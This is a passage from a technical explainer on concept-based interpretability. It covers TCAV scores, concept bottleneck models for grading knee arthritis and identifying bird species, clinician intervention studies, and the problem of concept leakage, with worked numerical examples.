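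Suppose a layer has only two activations, p and q. Two striped photographs give (3, 10) and (11, 4), and two random ones give (0, 6) and (8, 0). Neither activation alone separates the sets, because the first striped photograph has a lower p than the second random one, and the second striped photograph has a lower q than the first random one. A weighted sum does separate them, and the line 3p + 4q = 36.5 leaves the widest gap on both sides. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

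Now suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as h = 10p − p² + q. Its gradient is (10 − 2p, 1), so S = 0.6 × (10 − 2p) + 0.8. Four zebra photographs give:

| Zebra photograph | Activations (p, q) | Gradient of the zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 9) | (6, 1) | 4.4 |
| 2 | (4, 8) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (5, 7) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 4 | (6, 6) | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |

For the first photograph, moving the activations by 0.1 in the direction of v raises the zebra score from 25 to about 25.44. Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so the third photograph contributes as much as the first. The fourth photograph lies on the striped side of the boundary, but its zebra score would fall if its activations moved further in the direction of v, so a concept can be present in a photograph even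 when more of it would not raise the score.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for the zebra class. The researchers also found that "red" mattered for fire engines and that "female" was highly relevant to aprons, which suggests a gender bias.

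Kim et al. checked TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They trained the networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often a random word. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. All the networks relied more on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the balance varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

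They then showed Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The workers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This result is worse for saliency maps than the one with the foxes, because the caption had its own place at the bottom of the image and the workers only had to say which region mattered more. It is also hard to reconcile with the husky experiment, in which SmoothGrad helped people notice the background. Part of the reason may be that Colin's participants practised on 15 images with the model's answers, while these workers judged from four images at a time.

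### What a concept vector cannot settle

TCAV tests a trained model for a concept it may never have learned. If "striped" fails the significance test, the layer may contain no information about stripes, or it may represent them in a way that a linear classifier cannot separate. That classifier's accuracy on new images gives some guidance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in the higher layers. A concept bottleneck model avoids some of this uncertainty because it is trained with concept labels.

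The vector also depends on the example images. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties. If most of the striped examples show animals on grassland, the "striped" vector may partly represent grassland. In the two-activation layer, if grassland has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the zebra score rises only in that direction, the derivative along the "striped" vector is proportional to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. This is positive for every photograph, so stripes get a perfect TCAV score even though the model responds only to grassland. Repeating the test with new random photographs would not expose the mistake, because the striped examples stay the same. Comparing striped images with dotted and meshed ones, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues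 do in many of their experiments, helps only if the sets have similar backgrounds.

Even an accurate concept vector does not change the model, which can still reach its answer in other ways. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues altered an image of random noise until a network classified it as a zebra. The image's TCAV scores showed a different pattern from those of ordinary zebra images.

The difference matters when an expert disagrees with a model. The same team applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease had a relatively high score for the mild grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance in mild cases. TCAV helped her find the likely problem, but she could not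 use it to make the change, because the network had no separate value for aneurysms that she could correct and no weight on it that she could reduce.

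## The knee X-ray: predicting clinical findings before the grade

Koh and colleagues introduce their models with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with help from a machine-learning model. The model has predicted severe arthritis, and she wants to know whether it would still do so if it had not detected a bone spur. Like the eye doctor with the aneurysms, she is asking about a named finding, and a network trained end to end has no number that reliably represents that finding.

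A bone spur is a small outgrowth of bone at the edge of a joint. Its size varies, and it may be on the thigh bone or the shin bone, on the inner or the outer side, so no fixed group of pixels corresponds to it across X-rays. If the radiologist painted over the spur in an image editor and ran the model again, the new grade might reflect whatever she painted in its place, as in the deletion tests on saliency maps. If the model had missed a spur, she would have to draw one into the image.

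TCAV might find a direction among the network's activations that is associated with spurs. Koh and colleagues point out that, even then, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only the network's estimate of the spur changes.

### The argument for a bottleneck

Written out as an argument, the case for predicting the findings first has four premises:

1. People who work with a model need to question and correct its decisions in the terms they use themselves.
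2. They can do this only if the model has a separate value for each of those terms and computes its decision from those values.
3. Training on inputs and answers alone does not reliably produce such values.
4. For some tasks, experts can list the properties that settle the answer, and a network can learn to predict them from the raw input.

For those tasks, then, developers should train the network to predict the properties and let the decision depend on nothing else.

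Predicting the grade from the findings and nothing else rules out two similar designs. A multi-task network predicts the findings and the grade side by side from the same activations, so editing a finding doesn't change the grade. Another design passes both the findings and the image to the final stage. Editing the spur finding changes the grade, but the image still shows the spur, and the final stage may respond to it there. Koh and colleagues call this direct path from the image a side channel.

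The knee suits the argument unusually well because radiologists had a list of relevant properties long before the model existed. They grade the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is based on bone spurs, narrowing of the gap between the bones, and sclerosis (hardening of the bone next to the joint). Where no such list exists, Koh and colleagues suggest asking people to propose one, citing an earlier project in which online workers did this for recognising a painter's work, spotting deceptive reviews and identifying popular jokes. I expect a bottleneck to be riskier in such cases, since there is no standard definition of a popular joke, for example, and the list might omit the properties that matter most.

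The 2009 forerunners were *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, by Kumar, Berg, Belhumeur and Nayar, and *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, by Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling. Much of the early appeal was the ability to recognize unseen classes, as in the second paper. A system that had learned "striped" and "hoofed" from other animals could pick out a zebra from a description, without training on any photographs of zebras. After end-to-end networks became more accurate, bottlenecks were used mainly for such tasks, where examples are scarce and shared properties carry over to new categories. Koh and colleagues applied them to ordinary tasks with plenty of examples and showed that almost any modern network could be converted into one.

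A recent knee system combines trained networks with handwritten rules of the kind that solved the nine-pixel task. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Knee-xRAI*, train a network to outline the gap between the bones, and a formula then does the measuring. The program places 16 points along the lower edge of the thigh bone on each side of the joint, measures the distance from each to the shin bone, and keeps the smallest distance, w. If w₀ is the corresponding width in healthy knees, then

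narrowing = 100 × (1 − w / w₀).

With an invented healthy width of 20 pixels and a measured width of 8, the gap has narrowed by 60 per cent. A doctor who doubts that figure can check the outline and measure the gap herself. Koh and colleagues' concept predictor estimates narrowing without measuring the gap, so she could only compare its estimate with her own reading of the X-ray.

### Removing the spur

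Suppose that the label predictor f, which turns findings into a grade, were the formula

grade score = 0.2 + 0.9 × narrowing + 0.6 × spur.

These numbers are invented. For one X-ray, the concept predictor g estimates narrowing at 2 and the spur at 1, so the score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.6. On a scale from 0 to 3, this rounds to the most severe grade. The radiologist replaces the 1 for the spur with a 0 and runs f again. The score falls to 2.0, one grade lower, which answers her question. Replacing a predicted concept value by hand is called an *intervention*.

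She might do this to explain the prediction or to correct it, and the arithmetic is the same either way. If she agrees that there is a spur, the change from 2.6 to 2.0 is how much it contributed. If she can see that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, 2.0 is the corrected prediction.

In the actual knee model, f was a small three-layer neural network, so no single weight gave the contribution of a spur. That contribution might be large when the gap is wide and small when the gap has nearly closed. The intervention still works the same way, because it only requires running f on the edited list, but the result may differ from one patient to the next.

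The fall from 2.6 to 2.0 is a fact about the model, not the knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference with swelling. If swelling often accompanied severe arthritis but did not cause it, a model could still use swelling as evidence, and correcting a wrong value for it would tend to improve the predicted grade. But if a doctor reduced the swelling itself, the patient would still have arthritis.

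### Three ways to train the two parts

To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network and resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per finding. They then add a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for the difference between each unit's value and the radiologist's label. For X-ray i, let xᵢ be the pixels, cᵢ the list of recorded findings and yᵢ the recorded grade. L_C measures the error in the findings, added up over all of them, and L_Y measures the error in the grade. The team compared three schemes:

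- *Independent* training chooses g to minimise Σᵢ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ) and, separately, f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The label predictor learns only from the radiologists' findings, although in use it receives the predictions of g.
- *Sequential* training obtains g in the same way, fixes it, and then chooses f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). The label predictor learns from predicted findings, errors included.
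- *Joint* training chooses both at once to minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ L_C(g(xᵢ), cᵢ)], where λ is a positive number that sets how much the findings count.

Under independent and sequential training, g learns from the findings alone. Its value for "spur" estimates what a radiologist would have written, and the two schemes differ only in how f uses that estimate. Under joint training, g also learns from errors in the predicted grade, so its value for "spur" can move away from the radiologist's reading whenever that improves the grade prediction. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle units may represent anything. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes the risk as concepts drifting from their intended meanings. This drift is one source of leakage, which matters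 more in the bird experiments.

The choice of scheme also determines how correcting a finding affects the grade. Suppose g reports every spur at half its true size, an exaggerated version of an error a real network might make. An independently trained f learns a weight of 0.6 from the radiologists' own labels. For a spur of size 1, it receives 0.5 and adds 0.3 to the score, which is too little. If the radiologist changes the value to 1, f adds the correct 0.6. A sequentially trained f learns a weight of 1.2, which compensates for g's error, so it adds 0.6 without any correction. If the radiologist changes the value to 1, f adds 1.2, so an accurate correction makes the grade worse.

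### The osteoarthritis experiment

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset had 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point was one knee at one visit. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so the test set contained only people whose X-rays were not used in training.

The team used ten findings: narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint, and spurs and sclerosis at four places each. They dropped eight others, including cysts, because almost no X-rays showed them and adding them made the predicted grades less accurate. A radiologist therefore cannot get a prediction about cysts from this model. For people whose knees had never reached grade 2, the Initiative had recorded narrowing but not the other findings, so the team followed earlier work and entered these as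 zero. The label "no spur" is therefore an assumption for many of the healthier knees. Entering zeros also made it nearly impossible to distinguish grades 0 and 1 using the findings, so the team merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

The errors below are root mean square errors: square each error, average the squares and take the square root.

| Model | Error in the grade | Error in the findings |
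|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard end-to-end model | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) |
| Multi-task model | 0.425 | not given |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, and the sequential and joint versions were slightly better than the standard model. The gap of 0.023 is larger than the variation between training runs, but I doubt that the bottleneck explains all of it. Much of the gain may come from the extra labels. The standard model learned from grades alone, while the multi-task model, which has no bottleneck, also learned from the findings and came close to the best result.

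The right-hand column shows whether end-to-end training produces usable values by itself. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts the findings from a trained network's activations. The best probe had an error of 0.680, compared with about 0.53 for the sequential bottleneck, and its average correlation with the radiologists' labels was 0.72 instead of 0.84. The end-to-end network had learned a good deal about the findings, but less than a network trained on them. The bottleneck's own values were also far from perfect. The team rescaled each finding to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, roughly twice the bottleneck's.

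Bottleneck models also needed fewer X-rays. The sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. However, it needed more labels. A quarter of the training set is about 5,300 X-rays, each labeled with ten findings and a grade, for a total of about 58,700 labels, compared with 21,340 grades for the standard model. This trade-off makes sense when X-rays are hard to obtain and a doctor who is already looking at one can record a few more findings with little extra effort.

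Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a much simpler setting, in which all the relationships are linear and the inputs are normally distributed. They compare how far an independent bottleneck and a standard model each remain above the lowest achievable error as the training set becomes very large. The ratio of the two excess errors is at most

(σ_Y² × k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has no more than a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the limit rises to about a half. Bottlenecks should therefore help most when the concepts are few and people can label them more reliably than the answer.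 The knee data do not obviously meet the second condition, since two radiologists read each grade and a third settled certain disagreements, whereas only one recorded the spurs and sclerosis.

### Corrections taken from the file

In the intervention experiments, a program rather than a radiologist replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones, always in the same order, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two findings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three because only its label predictor had learned from true findings. Without corrections, it had been slightly less accurate than the others.

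Corrections worked less well in two variations. When the team trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its findings with the recorded ones slightly increased the error, because the model's values had moved too far from the findings they were named after. When the team replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though the model was about as accurate before them. The team could not explain this second result, which is a problem for anyone who wants f to be a readable formula like the one for the spur.

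Correcting predicted findings has had mixed results in later medical models. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced only the findings that the model had got wrong and measured the change in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. A doctor would gain less from the same model unless she could identify the wrong findings, as the program could.

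Correcting some of the findings can even make a model's answers worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges whether glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Correcting the most influential findings first improved its answers quickly, and most of the benefit came from about five of them. But when findings were corrected in random order, the results fell below those of the uncorrected model after more than two corrections. The findings depend on one another, so if someone corrects a tumour's size but leaves the old percentage change in place, the label predictor has to use a combination of values that no real patient could have.

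### When the findings are not enough

Recent medical studies differ on whether a bottleneck reduces accuracy. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports that a model that classifies bowel growths using 62 clinical concepts achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 95.2 per cent, comparable to its black-box baseline. For the knee, Irfan and colleagues found a large reduction. They measured agreement with the recorded grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large disagreements most. A classifier that used only their 50 measurements of narrowing, spurs and sclerosis scored 0.629, while one that also received the image through a side channel scored 0.844.

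The scale is nearly the same as in the 2020 experiment, and the X-rays come from the same initiative, so the contrast needs an explanation. Irfan and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of their measurements rather than to interpretability itself, and their other results support this. They had expert labels for only 400 to 500 images per finding, whereas Koh and colleagues had recorded findings for the whole training set. Their spur grades agreed poorly with the experts' (an average kappa of 0.38), and their sclerosis detector was only somewhat better than guessing. In a bottleneck model, such errors in g carry through to the predicted grade.

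Irfan and colleagues chose the more accurate version for use, then tested how much it relied on the measurements. Narrowing clearly mattered: when they set those measurements to zero, the share of grade 4 knees that the model identified fell from 88 per cent to none, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76 to 19 per cent. Doing the same to the spur measurements changed the kappa by less than 0.01. This result doesn't settle the radiologist's question. The spur may make almost no difference, or the model may be detecting it in the image, which it still receives through the side channel that recovered the accuracy.

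### Clinicians as users

Improving such a model's answers by having a program feed it the right findings does not show that doctors make better decisions with it. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Thirty-seven used attribution methods such as saliency maps, six used concepts, and only two used a concept bottleneck. The typical study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting a model's mistakes, and two of those found that they did.

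One of the two bottleneck studies, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes a model that decides whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring fetal growth. The model first outlines the anatomy, then scores properties such as symmetry and magnification, and uses these to make its decision. Clinicians from six hospitals found its explanations useful in 75.0 per cent of cases. Two experts who checked 120 images agreed with the explanations in 74.2 per cent, while the model's overall classification accuracy was 96.3 per cent. The agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a bottleneck can often reach the right answer through findings that an expert would dispute. The study did not test whether the explanations led anyone to take better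 scans.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let clinicians change the findings that a model had predicted. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70 per cent of these photographs correctly. The seven participants who changed at least one finding diagnosed 78.6 per cent of their cases correctly, and the other five 78.0 per cent.

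The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real benefit, but its details are still useful to compare with the simulations. The clinicians' changes generally made the findings more accurate or left them about as accurate as before. Yet the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve, and only 14 of the 93 changes altered its diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the findings differently from the clinicians. They also report that clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 65.6 per cent of the cases where they had intervened and 81.8 per cent of the others. They take this as a sign that intervening brings trust closer to the model's true accuracy, but clinicians could equally have intervened because they already disagreed with the model.

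The study had no group working without the model, as Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, object. Their own two experiments did, with 705 members of the public in place of clinicians. One group of participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart, with a model that was right on eight items out of ten:

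| Support | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Getting some kind of help mattered more than seeing the concepts. The difference between seeing only the answer and seeing the concepts was not statistically significant overall in either experiment. People used the controls sensibly, changing 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the right ones for sparrows. For emails, where the concepts included vaguer properties such as "operational tone", they changed 22 and 9 per cent. But about a third of those who could change the concepts never did. Leaving them out raises the accuracy for sparrows to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the answer alone, and makes no difference for emails. Some of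 that gain may reflect who chose to use the controls, since people who corrected the model may also have looked harder at the birds.

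## The bird photograph: whether a concept means what its name says

People who correct a model's concept values assume that the value called "bone spur" describes the bone spur. Most readers could not check this on an X-ray, but they can see whether a bird's wings are black. Koh and colleagues used bird photographs for their second task, and other researchers have since used the same photographs to test whether the values in a bottleneck describe the features they are named after.

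### One description for every crow

The collection, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the model has to name the species. Online workers with no special knowledge of birds had answered 312 yes-or-no questions about the photographs, such as whether the wings are black. Only one worker gave each answer, and for the same species, some workers described the belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. The team then kept only the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species.

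The vote removes many careless answers, but it also makes the labels describe the species rather than the individual bird in the photograph. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch still has the label "black wings", so the model can correctly predict a feature that the photograph does not show. If the males of a species are bright and the females brown, whichever sex appears more often in the photographs determines the colour labels for both. Koh and colleagues mention hidden parts, sex and age as exceptions, but consider the approximation mostly true for this collection.

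The labels are probably accurate as descriptions of each species. But every photograph of a species now has the same 112 labels, so a concept predictor could achieve perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and reproducing its list, without using the wings. This would not work for the knee X-rays, because radiologists recorded findings for each one, and two knees with the same grade could have different findings.

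| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attribute values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard end-to-end model | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Multi-task model | 16.2% | not given |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in the knee task. In the bird task, the sequential version's error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and the joint version's was 2.4 points higher. An attribute error rate of 3.4 per cent means that about four values per photograph differ from the species' list.

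The joint model has the lowest error of the three bottlenecks in both columns, but its low attribute error doesn't rule out that the values from the concept predictor g no longer mean what their names say. Joint training allows this, and for the birds the team set λ, the weight on the concept labels, to only 0.01. At the same setting, corrections had made the knee predictions worse, though the two tasks use different losses, so λ need not have the same effect on both.

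Koh and colleagues also had a program correct the attributes. It corrected them in groups, since a person who sees the wing can settle all the wing-colour entries at once. It used the species' values only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially only after several groups were corrected, and the independent model gained the most. The team calls these results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

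Another experiment tested whether a bottleneck makes a model less dependent on the background. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, each species had its own type of scene. All robins, for example, might appear against the sky. The researchers then reassigned the scenes for the test photographs. The standard model got 62.7 per cent of the species wrong, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6 per cent for the sequential one. Their explanation is that several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds during training and the background predicts it less well.

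The bottleneck therefore reduced the dependence on scenery but did not remove it. Attribute errors were about 7 per cent, twice the rate on the original photographs, so g had probably learned to use the scenery too. Koh and colleagues add that the bottleneck might give no advantage with another set of concepts or another kind of change to the photographs.

### From the pixels to the wing

In the bird model, the label predictor f is a single layer of weights, so a reader can see how much "black wings" counts towards "crow". But the concept predictor is Inception-v3, a large image network as opaque as any end-to-end classifier.

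Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tried to trace the attribute values that g computes back to the photograph using saliency maps. They compared a jointly trained model with an independently trained one, using training photographs for which both had predicted the attribute correctly. For "wing pattern", both models' maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", the maps from several saliency methods missed the leg. The researchers concluded that the concepts do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the pixels.

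The maps are too weak to support so strong a conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues had found that Integrated Gradients, the method behind the wing maps, can reproduce an object's outline even when much of the network is random, so a map that highlights the whole bird may partly reflect the photograph rather than what the network uses. A network also has to locate the wing before it can classify the pattern, and the head and tail help it do so. Even a map confined to the wing could not show whether the network used colour or pattern, as with the zebra's flank. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to studying concept bottlenecks.

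A more direct test is to change the photograph. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines the local region of a concept as the smallest set of pixels that determines it. A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not change its value. The researchers blacked out one body part at a time in the bird photographs and measured how far the attribute values moved on a scale from 0 to 1. Blacking out the part that an attribute describes moved its value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail covered, which the researchers attribute to inference from the body and head. Filling the gap with an average colour gave similar results, so the choice of black does not seem to explain the finding.

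Species-level labels reward a model for inferring a bird's tail colour from the rest of its body. A crow with a hidden tail has the same tail label as every other crow, so a model that needed to detect the tail would get such photographs wrong. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow by its head can likewise be fairly sure that its tail is black. But the inference can mislead a user who takes the model's value for "black tail" as evidence of what the photograph shows. If a crow has a few white tail feathers, the value may stay high, and the user cannot tell whether the model detected the tail.

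Raman and colleagues derive a limit on how well a predictor can do without the relevant part. Suppose that s other attributes can serve as cues to the tail colour, that each cue is present in at least a share β of the photographs, and that each one, when present, gives the wrong colour at most a share α of the time. Some predictor that uses only these cues then has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

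The second term is the chance that every cue is absent, calculated as if the cues occurred independently. With six cues, β = 0.5 and α = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 + 0.016, or about 3.6 per cent. The attribute error of the bird models is close to this, so a tail-colour predictor could have a similar error without ever using the tail.

Correlated attributes are only part of the explanation. Raman and colleagues also made artificial pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, and the shape in one position gave no information about the others. Their networks identified every shape correctly. The researchers then searched for changes outside a shape's position that would alter the network's value for that shape. These changes moved the values by at least 0.4 on average in every network, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The search can produce pictures unlike any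 in normal use, so it shows how far a value can move under the worst possible change. The patches on the birds are closer to changes that occur in normal use, such as a branch covering a tail.

More varied training data helped. In photographs of everyday scenes, labeled with the objects each picture contains, covering the relevant object changed the concept's predicted value by 0.144 and covering an unrelated one changed it by 0.095, a clearer difference than for the birds. Predictions for pictures that shared a concept's true value but differed in other ways also varied less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. Species-level labels limit this variety, since 200 species can supply at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes.

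Raman and colleagues consider two newer designs promising. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, and probabilistic concept bottleneck models (ProbCBMs) treat that list as uncertain. On the birds, both were more stable, but they responded to the named part hardly more than to an unrelated one. Covering the named part moved the values by 0.035 in CEMs and 0.008 in ProbCBMs, and covering an unrelated part moved them by 0.034 and 0.007.

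### When 0.9 and 0.7 stand for different birds

Even a concept predictor g that used only the wing could pass on more than whether the wing is black. Most concept bottleneck models give the label predictor f a score between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, and g gives 0.9 to photographs of the first and 0.7 to photographs of the second, perhaps because the second has a slight brown sheen. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "black wings" and the concept accuracy is perfect. But f can still tell the two species apart every time by checking whether the score is above 0.8. This is called *leakage*, which means that a concept's score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes.

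It is misleading to say that the model chose the first species because its wings are black, since the second species has black wings too. Corrections also go wrong when a user looking at the second species sees black wings, raises the value from 0.7 to 1, and turns a correct answer into an incorrect one.

Joint training encourages such differences because they can lower the total loss. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a score of 0.9 for a true attribute gives a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and a score of 0.7 gives −ln 0.7 = 0.357. If λ is 0.01, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 0.0025 to the total loss. Guessing between the two species gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 for each photograph, and the lower score can remove most of that. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the same effect with cats and dogs, which both have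 fur and a tail. The concept predictor can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, so f only has to compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

The two black-winged species also break an assumption behind the bottleneck, namely that the label depends on the input only through the concepts. In symbols,

I(y; x | c) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Once the concepts c are known, the photograph x should reveal nothing more about the species y. If "black wings" is the only concept, the two species have identical descriptions, while their photographs still differ. A model that passed on only the true value of the concept would have to guess. Knab and colleagues describe two possible results of such an incomplete list: the missing information is lost at the bottleneck, which costs accuracy, or it leaks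 through, which makes the concepts misleading.

Havasi and colleagues measure how complete a list is by the ratio

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Suppose there are four equally common species and two have black wings. Identifying the species requires two bits of information, and the true answer to "black wings?" provides one. If the photograph is enough to identify the species, C is 1/2. C reaches 1 when the concepts contain all the photograph's information about the species.

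### Irrelevant concepts that still predict

Leakage can occur even when g never learns from the final answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five, then trained g to answer two questions, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?". The correct answer to both was always no, so it could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then fixed g and trained f to tell odd from even using g's two scores. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, but f was right 69 per cent.

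The scores contained information about the picture besides whether it showed a 4. A score for "is it a 4?" depends on how far the picture lies from g's boundary for fours, and some digits lie nearer to it than others. The "4" scores correlated at −0.72 with the pictures' main direction of variation, and a model using that direction alone could tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against taking a useful concept score as evidence that the concept itself matters. For example, a score for "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease does not establish that tremors and the disease are closely related in the data.

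Their second experiment left out a concept. Each case had three independent random numbers, and the answer was yes if at least two were positive, but the model had concept values for only the first two. A model given just the true signs of those two numbers can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. Half of the yes cases have two positive signs and half have one, while half of the no cases have one and half have none. A random yes case and a random no case therefore tie a quarter of the time, and each tie counts as half a mistake. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept values also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

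Margeloiu and colleagues found the same pattern on the knee X-rays. They trained joint bottlenecks with one finding instead of ten and compared each with a model that received the radiologist's recorded value for that finding. With the recorded values, the error in the grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. The joint bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings, so a single value named for one finding carried nearly all the information the full model used.

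### Measuring the leak

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage, since scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both count as correct when the concept is present. In the information-theoretic terms used in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a value is *sufficient* for a concept if it retains all the information about the concept, and *minimal* if it contains only that information. High concept accuracy is a sign that the value is close to sufficient, but a sufficient value can carry any amount of other information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to recognise men stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

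The same work proposes a score called LEAK. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. Then, starting from the least correlated, it checks whether the learned values predict the answer better than the true ones do. The score is 0 if the learned values never do, and close to 1 if leakage is heavy.

Other measures estimate the extra information directly. If the two black-winged species in the example are equally common, the true value of "black wings" gives no information about which one is in the photograph, while the score gives one bit, so the leakage is one bit. In practice, researchers have to train another model to estimate these quantities, and the choice of model affects the result. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the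 most reliable estimates. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage, and left its use on real datasets to later work.

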